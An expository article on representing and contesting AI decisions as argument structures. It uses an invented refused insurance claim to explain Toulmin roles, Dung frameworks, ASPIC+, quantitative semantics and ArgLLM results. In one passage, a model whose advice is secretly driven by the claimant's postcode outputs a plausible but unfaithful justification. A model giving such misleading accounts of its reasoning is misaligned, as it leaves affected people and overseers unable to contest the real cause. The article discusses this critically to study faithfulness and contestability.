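# Representing and contesting the reasoning of AI systems as argument structures

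## What it means to write an AI system's reasoning as an argument

An argument structure records reasoning as a set of separate claims and shows which claims count for or against others. Computational argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies these structures, provides rules that a computer can use to work out which arguments survive the objections to them. Researchers in the field also use argument structures to explain the decisions of other AI systems, including language models. A person who receives a machine's decision, or has to approve it, can then find the claim or step that looks wrong and object to it.

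### A refused insurance claim

Take an invented case. A tenant asks her insurer to pay for water damage to a room. The insurer gives the file to a language model, and the model advises refusing. The dispute comes down to three arguments:

- S: mould on the wall shows that the damage was gradual, and the policy excludes gradual damage, so the insurer should refuse.
- A: the tenant reported a burst pipe, so the damage was sudden.
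- U: mould can form within days, so the mould does not show that the damage was gradual.

A claim in an argument is any statement that someone can accept or reject, as distinct from the tenant's insurance claim, which is a demand for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which premises offer support for a conclusion. The step from premises to conclusion is an inference. S contains two inferences. The first goes from "there is mould on the wall" to "the damage was gradual". The second combines that conclusion with "the policy excludes gradual damage" to reach "the insurer should refuse". The claim that the damage was gradual is therefore the conclusion of the first inference and a premise of the second.

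S does not explain why mould should count as a sign of gradual damage. It relies on a general assumption, something like "mould takes weeks to appear, so where there is mould the water has been there for weeks". The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called such an assumption a warrant. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) quotes the example that anyone found to be a child in a certain class "you may take to have been vaccinated". As "you may take" suggests, a warrant is a licence to draw a conclusion from the facts given as premises. Spinuzzi writes in reading notes on Toulmin's book that arguers state their data openly but generally leave the warrant implicit. So whoever writes down a model's reasoning will often have to supply the warrant, and may supply one that played no part in the model's answer.

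According to the notes, the scheme is also recursive. If someone asks how the insurer knows there is mould, the answer (a photograph from the loss adjuster, say) starts a smaller argument for that claim. One whole argument can also support another. For example, a plumber's invoice dated the day of the tenant's call would count in favour of A, and the structure would record a support link from the invoice to A.

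S is a defeasible argument, meaning that it holds until a good enough objection turns up. In a valid deductive argument, by contrast, true premises guarantee the conclusion and no added premise can change that (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The mould and the policy clause may both be real, but S may still lose its force once somebody mentions how fast mould grows. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, gives the example of an economics professor who says that lower taxes raise productivity. A listener has reason to believe him, but has to withdraw that belief on learning that the professor has political ambitions and that such people are often unreliable about taxes.

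Objections can strike an argument in different places, and Prakken's account separates three.

An attack on a conclusion gives a reason for the opposite conclusion. A attacks S in this way, because a burst pipe suggests sudden damage, while S concludes that the same damage was gradual, and both cannot be right. S also attacks A, because A's step from "she reported a burst pipe" to "the damage was sudden" is defeasible too, and the mould is evidence against it. The stronger argument prevails.

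An attack on a premise denies something the argument starts from. Suppose a surveyor wipes the dark patch and finds that it is soot rather than mould. S then has no basis, whether or not the claim about mould and time is true.

U is an undercut, meaning that it attacks the inference from the mould to gradual damage. If U holds, the mould is no longer a reason to conclude that the damage was gradual, though there is still mould and a pipe may well have been dripping behind that wall for a year. In Prakken's framework, an undercut succeeds without any comparison of strength because it states an exception to the rule that the argument uses. U can still be disputed, since an expert on damp could attack the claim that mould can form within days.

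Formal writers use "rebuttal" for an attack on a conclusion, such as A, but Toulmin used it for the circumstances in which a warrant loses its authority, which is much closer to U.

It is useful to tell the attacks apart because each needs different evidence. A needs the plumber's records, the soot claim needs a test of the patch, and U needs knowledge of mould. The distinction also shows which objections are possible, since only defeasible steps can be undercut or have their conclusions attacked. If the policy wording admits no exceptions, the step from "gradual damage" to "refuse" is strict, and the tenant has to attack one of its premises, either that the damage was gradual or that her policy contains the clause.

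### Three things called "the model's reasoning"

Suppose the insurer now tells the tenant that S was the model's reasoning. This could mean three things.

The system's reasoning could mean the computation that actually produced the advice, which is the long series of arithmetic operations the network performed on the file. This computation is not divided into premises and conclusions, and it may have no part that corresponds to "the damage was gradual".

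The system's "reasoning" could mean the text the model wrote before its answer, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought. The trace might mention the mould, include a question about the pipe, cite the exclusion and end in a refusal. A language model produces each word based on the words before it, so the trace can influence the answer. But a given sentence in the trace may not have affected the answer.

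Or it could mean a justification, an argument for refusing that would survive a challenge from the tenant. A lawyer who had never seen the model could write one, because its quality depends on the mould, the pipe and the policy, not on what happened in the network.

Philosophers draw a similar division for people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an argument can be an internal mental entity, a communicative one such as a speech act, or an abstract object that logicians study apart from anyone's thinking or speaking. Philosophers disagree about how reasoning relates to argumentation. Many hold that reasoning is private thought and argumentation is public exchange, while others hold that reasoning is largely an internalized form of arguing. Experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network's computation has parts that can properly be called premises, since neither view settles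 this.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a written reason reflects the computation that caused the model's answer. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) write in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that explanations should reflect the true reasoning of the models they explain. Faithfulness is separate from the quality of the reason, and the case can show how much the two may differ.

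Suppose the insurer trained its model on old decisions, in which staff refused most claims from the tenant's postcode, and the postcode now drives the model's advice. When the insurer asks for reasons, the model outputs S. A surveyor then opens the wall, finds a joint that has leaked for two years, and confirms that this particular mould took months to grow. A was mistaken, U fails on the facts, and S is a sound justification, so the insurer is entitled to refuse. S is still false as a report of how the model reached its advice, because the model would have advised refusal even if the file had shown a clean, dry wall and a burst pipe. It will give the same advice on the next claim from that postcode, even if that claimant's pipe really did burst.

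A model may just as easily go from mould to gradual damage to refusal, so that S describes its reasoning exactly and U exposes a bad step in it. A faithful record of poor reasoning is useful because it shows a critic which step to challenge, and Leofante and colleagues value faithfulness for this reason. A tenant who receives an unfaithful S will pay for an expert on mould and may win that point, while the postcode continues to affect the decision. There are probably many cases in between, where the mould and the postcode both contributed and S describes only part of the reasoning.

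### From Toulmin to language models

The idea of writing reasons in this form is older than the AI systems it is now applied to. Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) attacked the assumption that every significant argument fits the deductive forms of mathematical logic. Toulmin distinguished the parts of an argument by their roles (data, warrant, backing for the warrant) and allowed for exceptions. On Prakken's reading, he also held that an argument outside mathematics is valid if someone has properly defended it in a dispute, by standards that vary from field to field. The philosopher John Pollock argued in the 1970s that the principles by which people acquire knowledge are defeasible. He later built a formal system on this idea, which inspired the argumentation logics of AI.

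Dung (1995) made the subject computational. He credited Toulmin with an excellent account of how arguments are built, but he wanted a scientific account of the principle "The one who has the last word laughs best", and ways to implement it on a computer. His argumentation frameworks represent S, A and U as three dots, with arrows for the attacks between them. U attacks S, S attacks A, and nothing attacks U. U is therefore the last word, so S is rejected and A, whose only attacker was S, is accepted. The frameworks leave out everything inside an argument and, as Prakken notes, don't specify how to construct an argument or what counts as attacking one. Later frameworks put the premises and inferences back.

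Argument-based explanation of AI grew out of this work. In their 2021 IJCAI survey, *Argumentative XAI*, Čyras, Rago and colleagues found it used in recommender systems, classifiers, planners and schedulers, but only sparingly in machine learning, where they thought the demand for explanation was strongest. One obstacle was that, until recently, people often had to write the knowledge base and its rules by hand before a system could produce any arguments (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026, *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*). A language model can now draft claims and objections from ordinary text, such as an insurance file.

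### Reporting a decision and making one

An argument structure can be the procedure by which an AI system decides, or it can report on a system that decided by other means. Čyras and colleagues call explanations of the first kind intrinsic and those of the second kind post-hoc.

One of their intrinsic examples is a film recommender that did not suggest *Hulk* to a user named Ana. The system had built an argument for recommending the film and an argument against, and it decided against because the second argument defeated the first. To explain the decision, the system only needs to show those arguments and which one defeated the other.

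A post-hoc argument structure is fitted to an existing system, and the fit can be exact or approximate. For a program that assigns jobs to machines, it can be exact, with every schedule matching one set of arguments and every flaw in the schedule appearing as a flaw in that set. For a recommender that calculates predicted ratings by passing numbers along the connections between items and their features, researchers drew a graph that keeps only whether each connection pushed a rating up or down. The survey calls such a graph approximate, but warns that its categories are not sharply separated and that some systems are hybrids.

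In the insurance case, S is a report if the network outputs a refusal and someone then draws up the argument, whether from the model's trace or from its answer to the question "why?". S is the procedure if the model proposes arguments on both sides, a separate program called a solver computes which of them stand, and the advice follows from the result. Vasileiou and colleagues argue for this second arrangement. They say that ordinary explanation explains the decision that reasoning produces, whereas their approach lets people inspect and change the reasoning itself. In their example, a system recommends a drug because the symptoms match a condition and the drug treats it. A physician adds that the patient has a contraindication, and the solver recomputes the whole graph, which may reverse the recommendation. They are proposing a research programme, and they concede that current prototypes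 work only in constrained settings.

This arrangement guarantees faithfulness only from the graph onward. If the solver computes the advice from S, A and U, then those arguments did produce the advice. But a language model wrote the arguments, and the graph does not show how it produced them. The postcode could still affect the advice at this stage if, for one street, the model readily writes S but omits U. The solver would then correctly derive its advice from a one-sided set of arguments.

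The person affected by a decision gets different things from the two uses. Leofante and colleagues cite the European Union's data protection regulation, which lists the right to contest an automated decision among a person's safeguards, and the OECD's principle that people harmed by an AI system should get enough plain information to challenge the outcome. They distinguish three targets for a challenge. The tenant can contest the refusal itself, which strictly requires no explanation. She can contest how the model reached it, for instance the step from mould to gradual damage. She, or a regulator acting for many tenants, can also contest the model as a whole for treating every mouldy wall as an old leak.

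To contest more than the outcome of a decision, a person has to see the reasoning behind it, and some ways of showing that reasoning are more useful than others. In one example, a bank's model refuses loans to applicants without continuous employment and counts any career break as an interruption. An applicant who learns only that "career breaks" weighed against her has little basis for an objection. If she can see the rule, she can object that it penalises parental leave.

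If an argument structure faithfully reports the network's reasoning, the tenant can learn from it what to argue against. But refuting S doesn't change the network that advised refusal, so a person at the insurer has to reopen the case. If the argument structure is itself the decision procedure, she can add U herself and the solver has to take it into account. The refusal then either lapses or rests on another argument, which she can read and attack next. Her neighbour doesn't benefit unless the insurer also applies the correction to other files.

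## Choosing a notation and calculating which claims stand

Before a solver can take the tenant's objection into account, somebody has to write S, A and U in a form a computer can read. Researchers use several notations, each of which keeps some features of an argument and drops others. The result also depends on the method of calculation. Given the same arguments and scores, one common formula favours paying the tenant and another favours refusing her.

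### Toulmin's six roles and the TRACE record

Toulmin's layout has six roles: claim, grounds (the data offered for it), warrant, backing for the warrant, qualifier and rebuttal. The qualifier states how firmly the claim holds, and a rebuttal, in Toulmin's sense, is an exception. In Toulmin's example, retold in *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject. The warrant is that people born there are generally British subjects, the backing is the relevant statutes, and the rebuttal is that both his parents might have been aliens.

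The first step of S fits the layout as follows.

| Role | Content | State |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The damage was gradual | Stated |
| Grounds | There is mould on the wall | Stated |
| Warrant | Mould takes weeks to appear | Reconstructed |
| Backing | None in the file | Absent |
| Qualifier | None; the model wrote "shows" | Absent |
| Rebuttal | Unless this mould formed within days | Elicited |

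The right-hand column comes from TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence), a record format that Chang and Chang propose for AI systems that act on their own conclusions. A role is "stated" if the source contains it, "elicited" if the source supplied it when asked, and "reconstructed" if the evaluator filled it in. A role can also be absent, or contradicted by the source's other statements. The format includes a score for how much of the argument the evaluator had to reconstruct.

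TRACE records are append-only. If the surveyor later finds that the mould is soot, the correction is added as a linked revision, and the version the insurer acted on remains readable. The older Argument Interchange Format stores the structure of arguments, and TRACE also stores the verdict, the tests the argument failed and the evidence still missing. Chang and Chang specify the format but leave its evaluation to future work, so the case for using TRACE is based on its design.

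Toulmin's layout suits a record that people will read, because a claims handler can fill it in without training in logic and the empty rows show what to ask next. Two analysts may still disagree about which statements are grounds and which are warrant. The layout also has no rule for settling a dispute, so S and A can each fill all six rows without bringing the insurer closer to a decision.

### Dung's graphs of attacks

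Dung's abstract frameworks drop all six roles and keep only the attacks between arguments. Borg and Bex (2024), in *Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation*, give the standard definitions:

- A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- An admissible set is conflict-free and defends all its members.
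- A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends.
- The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension.
- A preferred extension is a complete extension that is not part of a larger one.

*Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) describes how a program can find the grounded extension. The program starts with the empty set, repeatedly collects every argument that the current set defends, and stops when the set no longer changes. The first round therefore collects the arguments that nothing attacks.

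Suppose S and A are the only arguments, and they attack each other. Both have attackers, so the first round collects nothing and the grounded extension is empty. Each can defend itself by attacking back, so {S} and {A} are the preferred extensions. If we add U, which attacks S, the first round collects U, which has no attackers. The second round adds A, because U attacks A's only attacker. The third changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {U, A}.

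| Arguments and attacks | Grounded | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| S and A attack each other | empty | {S} and {A} |
| The same, and U attacks S | {U, A} | {U, A} |
| The same, and an expert on damp (D) attacks U | {D} | {D, S} and {D, A} |

The last row shows that defeating an objection doesn't prove the argument it was aimed at. When D defeats U, S returns to its deadlock with A.

In a deadlock, the insurer's decision depends on who has the burden of proof. An argument is sceptically accepted if every extension contains it and credulously accepted if at least one does. Under preferred semantics, S and A are both credulously accepted in the first row, and neither is sceptically accepted. If the insurer has to establish that the exclusion applies, S must be sceptically accepted, so the refusal fails. If the tenant has to show that the damage was sudden, she loses on the same graph. Someone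 has to settle the burden of proof outside the graph and write it into the record.

Dung's frameworks are attractive because the result follows from a short list of attacks that anyone can check by hand. However, they can require accepting an argument that is still in doubt. Once U defeats S, any complete extension that contains U must also contain A, even if nobody has looked for a burst pipe. *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation* (2026) develops semantics in which a person may reject some defended arguments because of doubt alone.

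The frameworks also lack support links. Bipolar frameworks add them, but *Collective Argumentation* (2021) distinguishes several meanings of "support". Suppose the plumber's invoice supports A but turns out to be forged. If the link means necessary support, A cannot stand without the invoice, so it falls. If it means deductive support, accepting the invoice would have required accepting A, but A can stand without it. If it means evidential support, every ordinary argument needs the backing of at least one argument that requires no support itself, so A falls unless the tenant has other evidence. A record with support links should state which meaning it uses.

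### Rules and premises

In an abstract framework, a person or a model has to list the attacks and may miss one. Structured argumentation derives them from the content of the arguments. In the ASPIC family of frameworks, as *Technical Report of "Deductive Joint Support for Rational Unrestricted Rebuttal"* (2020) explains, arguments come from applying strict and defeasible rules to premises. The insurance file could contain four premises: there is mould on the wall, the policy excludes gradual damage, the tenant reported a burst pipe, and this kind of mould can form within days. It would also need some rules:

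- r1 (defeasible): if there is mould, the damage was gradual.
- r2 (defeasible): if the tenant reported a burst pipe, the damage was not gradual.
- r3 (strict): if the damage was gradual and the policy excludes gradual damage, refuse.
- r4 (defeasible): if this mould can form within days, r1 does not apply.

A program chains r1 and r3 to build S, and uses r2 to build A and r4 to build U. It then looks for conflicts. The conclusion of A contradicts the intermediate conclusion of S, so A and the first step of S attack each other. U denies that r1 applies, so the program records an undercut. It then evaluates the resulting graph under Dung's semantics, and U and A stand as before. The second step of S depends on the first, so both are rejected and no argument for refusal remains.

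Unlike the abstract graph, the derivation shows which step U disables and that nothing has attacked the policy clause. U also counts against every argument that uses r1, including a second argument about mould with different wording.

ASPIC+, the best-known member of the family, satisfies a closure condition under grounded and preferred semantics, which means that if the premises of a strict rule stand, so does its conclusion. The insurer therefore could not end up with a record that accepts that the damage was gradual and that the policy excluded it, but leaves refusal undecided. A project in the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) chose ASPIC+ because it shows the internal structure of arguments and the nature of the attacks between them, and still allows evaluation by Dung's methods.

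Rules can also have priorities. A legal precedent can be written as one defeasible rule for the plaintiff, one for the defendant, and a priority rule that decides between them (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025, *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*). If an earlier case had ranked reports of burst pipes above mould, r2 would take priority over r1, and A would defeat S even without U.

Assumption-based argumentation reaches a similar result more simply, using one type of rule and representing everything open to dispute as an assumption. The first step of S would become "if there is mould, and mould grew here at its usual slow rate, the damage was gradual". U attacks the assumption about the growth rate by supporting its contrary. This makes the warrant explicit, because nobody can undercut the step until someone has written down what it assumes. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based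 Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach by calculating degrees of strength for the assumptions.

Writing the rules takes work. Whoever writes the file has to decide whether r3 is strict, and marking it strict by mistake would rule out the objection that the insurer has waived the clause in similar cases. A language model can draft the rules, but then someone has to check the translation into rules as well as the argument itself.

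### Numerical strengths

A QBAF can express how much better S is than A, which Dung's graphs and priority rules cannot. It gives each argument a base score and calculates a final strength from the argument's attackers and supporters. Suppose the decision to refuse is an argument with base score 0.5. S (base score 0.8) supports it, A (0.6) attacks it, and U (0.5) attacks S. The graph omits the mutual attack between S and A because that would create a loop. Without loops, a program can calculate the strengths in order, starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and ending with the decision.

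A common formula is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply it to arguments that language models write. It first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters:

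F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁) × (1 − v₂) × … × (1 − vₙ)

If there are no attackers or no supporters, the corresponding F is 0. Write v⁻ for the combined attack, v⁺ for the combined support and b for the base score. The final strength is then:

- b, if v⁻ = v⁺
- b − b × (v⁻ − v⁺), if v⁻ is larger
- b + (1 − b) × (v⁺ − v⁻), if v⁺ is larger

Without U, the support for refusal is 0.8 and the attack is 0.6. Support is larger by 0.2, so refusal scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. With U, S drops to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The attack now exceeds the support by 0.2, so refusal scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the insurer refuses at 0.5 or above, adding U reverses the decision. Freedman and colleagues also use a threshold of 0.5, which they say they neither tuned nor tested.

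DF-QuAD is called "discontinuity-free" because it avoids a fault in an earlier formula, QuAD, which *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) describes. When an argument has both attackers and supporters, QuAD averages the score it would get from the attacks alone and the score it would get from the supports alone. With A as its only attacker, refusal would score 0.2. Adding a supporter with a strength of zero would raise the score to 0.35. In DF-QuAD, such a supporter changes nothing.

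Anyone who audits such a calculation needs all the base scores, including that of the decision itself. In an illustration by Freedman and colleagues, a claim about the astronomer Kepler has a supporter at 0.85, an attacker at 0.70 and a final score of 0.75. DF-QuAD would give the claim only 0.575 if it started from a neutral base score of 0.5. A result of 0.75 requires a base score of about 0.71, so the claim would have started well above neutral.

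### Where the attack landed

The final 0.4 for S doesn't show what kind of objection weakened it. If U were replaced with the surveyor's finding that the mould is soot, also given 0.5, S and refusal would still both fall to 0.4. An argument that the damage was sudden would have the same effect if someone entered it as an attack on S. A QBAF has only one type of attack, so it doesn't distinguish an undercut from a denial of the premise or the conclusion. A reader may still see the difference in the wording of U, but the wording doesn't affect the calculation.

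Edge weights recover part of the distinction. Suppose the supporting argument is "there is mould on the wall", with strength 0.8, and its link to refusal has a weight of 0.5 because mould is doubtful evidence of gradual damage. The formula multiplies the two, so the argument contributes 0.4. Refusal again scores 0.4, but the record now shows that the fact is well supported and the link is weak.

Rating arguments and links separately may also improve accuracy. Han and colleagues asked a language model to rate arguments from six collections of debates and discussions, 2,186 yes-or-no cases in all. Their method predicted the outcome in 78.41% of cases with separate ratings, against 76.72% with one combined rating. The gain is small, and it comes from one pairing of models.

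An edge weight is still a fixed number. If U only helps to set the weight, U doesn't appear in the graph, so nobody can attack it there. Higher-order frameworks solve this by letting arguments attack links. In *Higher-Order Quadripolar Argumentation Framework and Encoded Semantics* (2026), links have values of their own, and an attack takes full effect only if both the attacker and the attacking link have the value 1. Naming the rules in structured argumentation has much the same benefit. For a decision that someone will contest, it seems safer to keep a structured version of each argument and calculate the scores from that.

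### The same reason entered twice

Suppose the model also paraphrases S as "fungal growth on the plaster indicates a long-standing leak, which the policy does not cover". If the system enters this as a second supporter with a base score of 0.8, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. Refusal then rises from 0.6 to 0.68, even though the file contains no new evidence.

The copy also protects the refusal from the tenant's objection. If U attacks only the original, the combined support is 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88 and refusal scores 0.64. The same objection, which overturned the decision before the copy was added, now has little effect on it. Even if the tenant notices the paraphrase and attacks both versions, refusal scores 0.52 and the insurer still refuses.

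The fault comes from the formula for F, which also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events occurs. The formula is therefore reasonable for independent evidence. If the second argument had rested on a moisture reading from deep inside the wall, a rise to 0.68 would have made sense. But DF-QuAD cannot distinguish new evidence like this from a rewording of the first argument.

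Language models readily produce such repetitions, especially when several models contribute. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-duplicates in these discussions often push strengths towards their limits. Its filter turns each statement into a vector and drops a candidate whose vector is too similar to those of arguments one level up or of others attached to the same parent. Because the filter relies on wording, it may keep the paraphrase "fungal growth on the plaster" and discard a sound objection that differs from an earlier argument by a single "not". *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) discusses similarity measures that compare premises and conclusions instead, and one of its conditions requires two arguments with no content in common to score zero. On such a measure, S and its paraphrase are nearly identical, provided that somebody has translated both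 into logic correctly.

Another option is to change the formula. *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics* (2024) compares semantics that give more weight to the number of attackers with others that give more weight to their quality. A rule that counts only the strongest supporter would keep refusal at 0.6 however often the model repeated S. But it would also leave out the moisture reading, and U would have no effect if it attacked only one copy of S, because the other copy would still be the strongest supporter.

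Abstract frameworks also have a version of the problem. Consider a Dung graph in which S and A attack each other and U attacks only S. The grounded extension is {U, A}. Adding a copy of S that also exchanges attacks with A shrinks the extension to {U}, because the copy keeps A in deadlock. In the structured version, both wordings use r1, so U disables them together. This is a strong practical reason to translate arguments into rules before counting them.

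### Quadratic energy on the same case

The main alternative to DF-QuAD is the quadratic energy semantics, and *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) presents the two side by side. Quadratic energy subtracts the total strength of the attackers from that of the supporters to get a balance, E. It then applies a curve that flattens small differences: h(x) = x² / (1 + x²) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise. The final strength is b + (1 − b) × h(E) − b × h(−E).

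Without U, the balance for refusal is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Since h(0.2) is about 0.038, refusal scores 0.519. With U, S falls only to 0.64, because h(0.5) is 0.2. The balance for refusal is then 0.04, and refusal scores 0.501.

| Arguments in the graph | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| S and A | 0.60 | 0.519 |
| S, A and U | 0.40 | 0.501 |
| S twice, A | 0.68 | 0.750 |
| S twice, A, and U against one copy | 0.64 | 0.707 |
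| S twice, A, and U against both copies | 0.52 | 0.658 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the tenant wins under DF-QuAD but loses by less than 0.001 under quadratic energy. U tips the decision if its base score is above 0.25 under DF-QuAD, or above about 0.58 under quadratic energy. The two methods differ more when the objection is conclusive and U scores 1. DF-QuAD then reduces S to 0, as one would expect when an inference has failed completely. Quadratic energy reduces S only to 0.4, because h(1) is one half and a single attacker can therefore remove at most half of its target's base score.

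DF-QuAD can stop responding to new arguments when existing ones have the maximum strength of 1. If one supporter of refusal has strength 1, the combined support is 1 and further supporters make no difference. If one attacker also has strength 1, refusal stays at its base score whatever other supporters or attackers people add. With quadratic energy, new arguments still change the score in both situations because strengths are added without a ceiling, but this also means that repetition inflates scores more than it does in DF-QuAD.

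Both formulas combine the incoming strengths, then use the result to adjust the base score. *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs* (Kampik, Potyka and colleagues, 2024) lists five semantics of this type, and more keep appearing, for instance in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026). The insurance file gives no basis for choosing among them. An insurer should at least settle on a formula before seeing the case, and send the file to a person when two reasonable formulas disagree, as they do here.

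Experiments give only limited guidance on whether to use numbers. In the debate cases, Han and colleagues got 78.41% from DF-QuAD with edge weights and 75.39% from a version in which a language model decided using credibility scores and the grounded extension. The order reversed on CONFACT, a fact-checking test with conflicting web sources, where the grounded version scored 80.33% with ten retrieved passages and a numerical version using quadratic energy scored 69.51%. These differences may not come from the semantics alone, because a language model makes the final decision in the grounded version. In 73% of the CONFACT cases, the grounded extension contained every piece of evidence, so in those cases it can't have helped the model tell good evidence from bad.

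### How much each argument contributed

When the insurer tells the tenant that refusal scored 0.4, she may ask how much the mould affected that score. Kampik and colleagues compare four ways of measuring this, and each gives S a different value in the DF-QuAD version of the case.

The simplest method, removal, is to delete S and recalculate. Refusal then scores 0.2 instead of 0.4, so S contributed 0.2. That figure includes the effect of U weakening S. Intrinsic removal excludes this effect by first deleting every attack and support aimed at S. Refusal then scores 0.6 with S and 0.2 without it, so S contributed 0.4.

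Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average an argument's effect over all the orders in which the arguments could be added. Adding S raises refusal by 0.4 if it comes before U and by 0.2 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The gradient measures how much refusal changes per unit change in a base score, for a small change. For S it is 0.25, so raising S's base score from 0.80 to 0.84 would raise refusal by 0.01.

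| Argument | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| A | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| U | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |

The measures suit different questions. Removing U shows the tenant whether the insurer would have refused without it, since the score would then have been 0.6. Shapley values divide up the overall change from 0.5 to 0.4, and they always add up to the exact difference (here 0.3 − 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.1). The intrinsic values also add up in this example, but they don't always. If she can add only one more piece of evidence, the gradient suggests strengthening A, since each point added there lowers the refusal score by half a point.

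Across the five semantics they studied, Kampik and colleagues found that no measure has all three desired properties: only removal always matches the effect of deleting an argument, only Shapley values always add up to the total change, and only the gradient reliably predicts the effect of a small adjustment. The first and third properties can conflict. In their example, an argument with base score 0.5 supports one supporter and two attackers of a decision. Its presence lowers the decision's strength from 0.5 to about 0.37, so its contribution measured by removal is negative. Yet raising its base score above 0.5 makes the decision stronger again.

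Such reversals can happen only when an argument reaches the decision by more than one route. Freedman and colleagues restrict their graphs to trees, in which each argument has a single path to the decision. If that path contains an odd number of attacks, the argument counts against the decision, as U does, and if the number is even, it counts in favour. Jin and colleagues also use trees. They cut one link at a time and recalculate, which gives the same result as removing the argument, and then report the argument and the chain of arguments with the largest effect.

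Removing one argument at a time understates the effect of duplicated arguments. With two copies of S and no U, deleting either copy lowers refusal only from 0.68 to 0.60, so each appears to contribute 0.08. Deleting both lowers it to 0.2, a joint contribution of 0.48. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025) extends the measures to sets of arguments, so the joint figure can be reported. If the report covered only single removals, the tenant would read that each argument about mould had a minor effect, when the refusal depends entirely on the mould.

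## Making a language model answer through explicit arguments

The calculations above took the arguments and base scores as given. Freedman and colleagues designed the argumentative language model, or ArgLLM, to judge whether claims are true. It gets both the arguments and their base scores by prompting a language model, then uses a formula to decide. It is a simple working example of an argument structure used to make a decision rather than report one.

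### The ArgLLM procedure

Suppose the insurer enters the claim "the insurer should refuse to pay for this damage". The program then takes four steps.

1. It asks the language model for one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. The model may answer "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument. Here it might write S and A.
2. It shows the model each argument again and asks how likely the argument is to be valid, from 0% to 100%. The answer becomes the argument's base score.
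3. It calculates the strength of the claim with DF-QuAD.
4. It outputs "true" if the strength is above 0.5, and "false" otherwise.

The prompt in the second step instructs the model to consider both whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes the claim. A low score for S could therefore mean that the model rated the mould as unlikely to be there, or that it rated mould as weak evidence.

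Freedman and colleagues define the procedure for trees of any size but tested only two sizes. A tree of depth 1 has one argument supporting the claim and one attacking it. At depth 2, the program also prompts the model for a supporter and an attacker of each of these, making six arguments besides the claim. The tenant's objection U can appear only at depth 2, as the attacker of S. S has only one attacker, so if the model instead questions whether the patch is mould at all, the tree leaves out U.

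The claim at the root of the tree also needs a base score. The program can set it to a neutral 0.5 or prompt the model to rate its confidence that the claim is true. The second option adds a judgement that has no argument attached.

### What the root score can override

With a neutral root, DF-QuAD gives the claim a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (v⁺ − v⁻). At depth 1, the claim is therefore judged true exactly when the supporter's score (v⁺) is higher than the attacker's (v⁻). Any reasonable formula would give the same verdict here. Freedman and colleagues also ran their tests with quadratic energy, and in this setting each model's accuracy was the same as with DF-QuAD.

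Estimating the root score b changes the decision rule. If b is above 0.5, the attacker's score must exceed the supporter's by at least 1 − 0.5/b for the claim to be judged false. When b is 0.9, that margin is 0.44.

Suppose the model is 90% confident that the insurer should refuse, but gives S a score of 0.6 and A a score of 0.8. With a neutral root, refusal scores 0.4 and the tenant wins. If the root is instead set to the model's confidence, refusal scores 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.72 and she loses. Her record would show that the argument on her side was the stronger of the two, but it would give no reason for the 0.9 that she could dispute.

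The Kepler example from the previous section, the claim that Spain once banned his works, has the same feature. With a root score of about 0.71 and a supporter at 0.85, even an attacker with the maximum score of 1 would leave the claim at about 0.60, too high to be judged false. With a neutral root, an attacker at 0.86 would have been enough. The attacking argument is also weak. It has a score of 0.70, but it begins "Without access to precise historical records", which is about missing evidence and gives no reason to think that Spain never banned the books.

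### How accurate the answers are

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true and half false. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim has claims that take several steps of inference to judge, and MedClaim comes from medical board exams. The researchers ran seven models on all three sets and the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim only.

The three baselines were asking the model directly whether the claim is true, asking for its confidence and counting anything above 50% as true, and chain-of-thought. The confidence baseline is the most informative comparison because it uses the same question that produces the estimated root, so the difference between its results and those with the estimated root shows what the arguments add.

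The table gives some of the results at depth 1.

| Model and claims | Direct question | Confidence | Chain-of-thought | Arguments, neutral root | Arguments, confidence as root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | 77% | 77% | 76% | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | 73% | 70% | 72% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 77% | 74% | 75% | 66% | 74% |
| Mistral, MedClaim | 55% | 57% | 61% | 50% | 53% |
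| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 85% | 82% | 85% | 74% | 83% |

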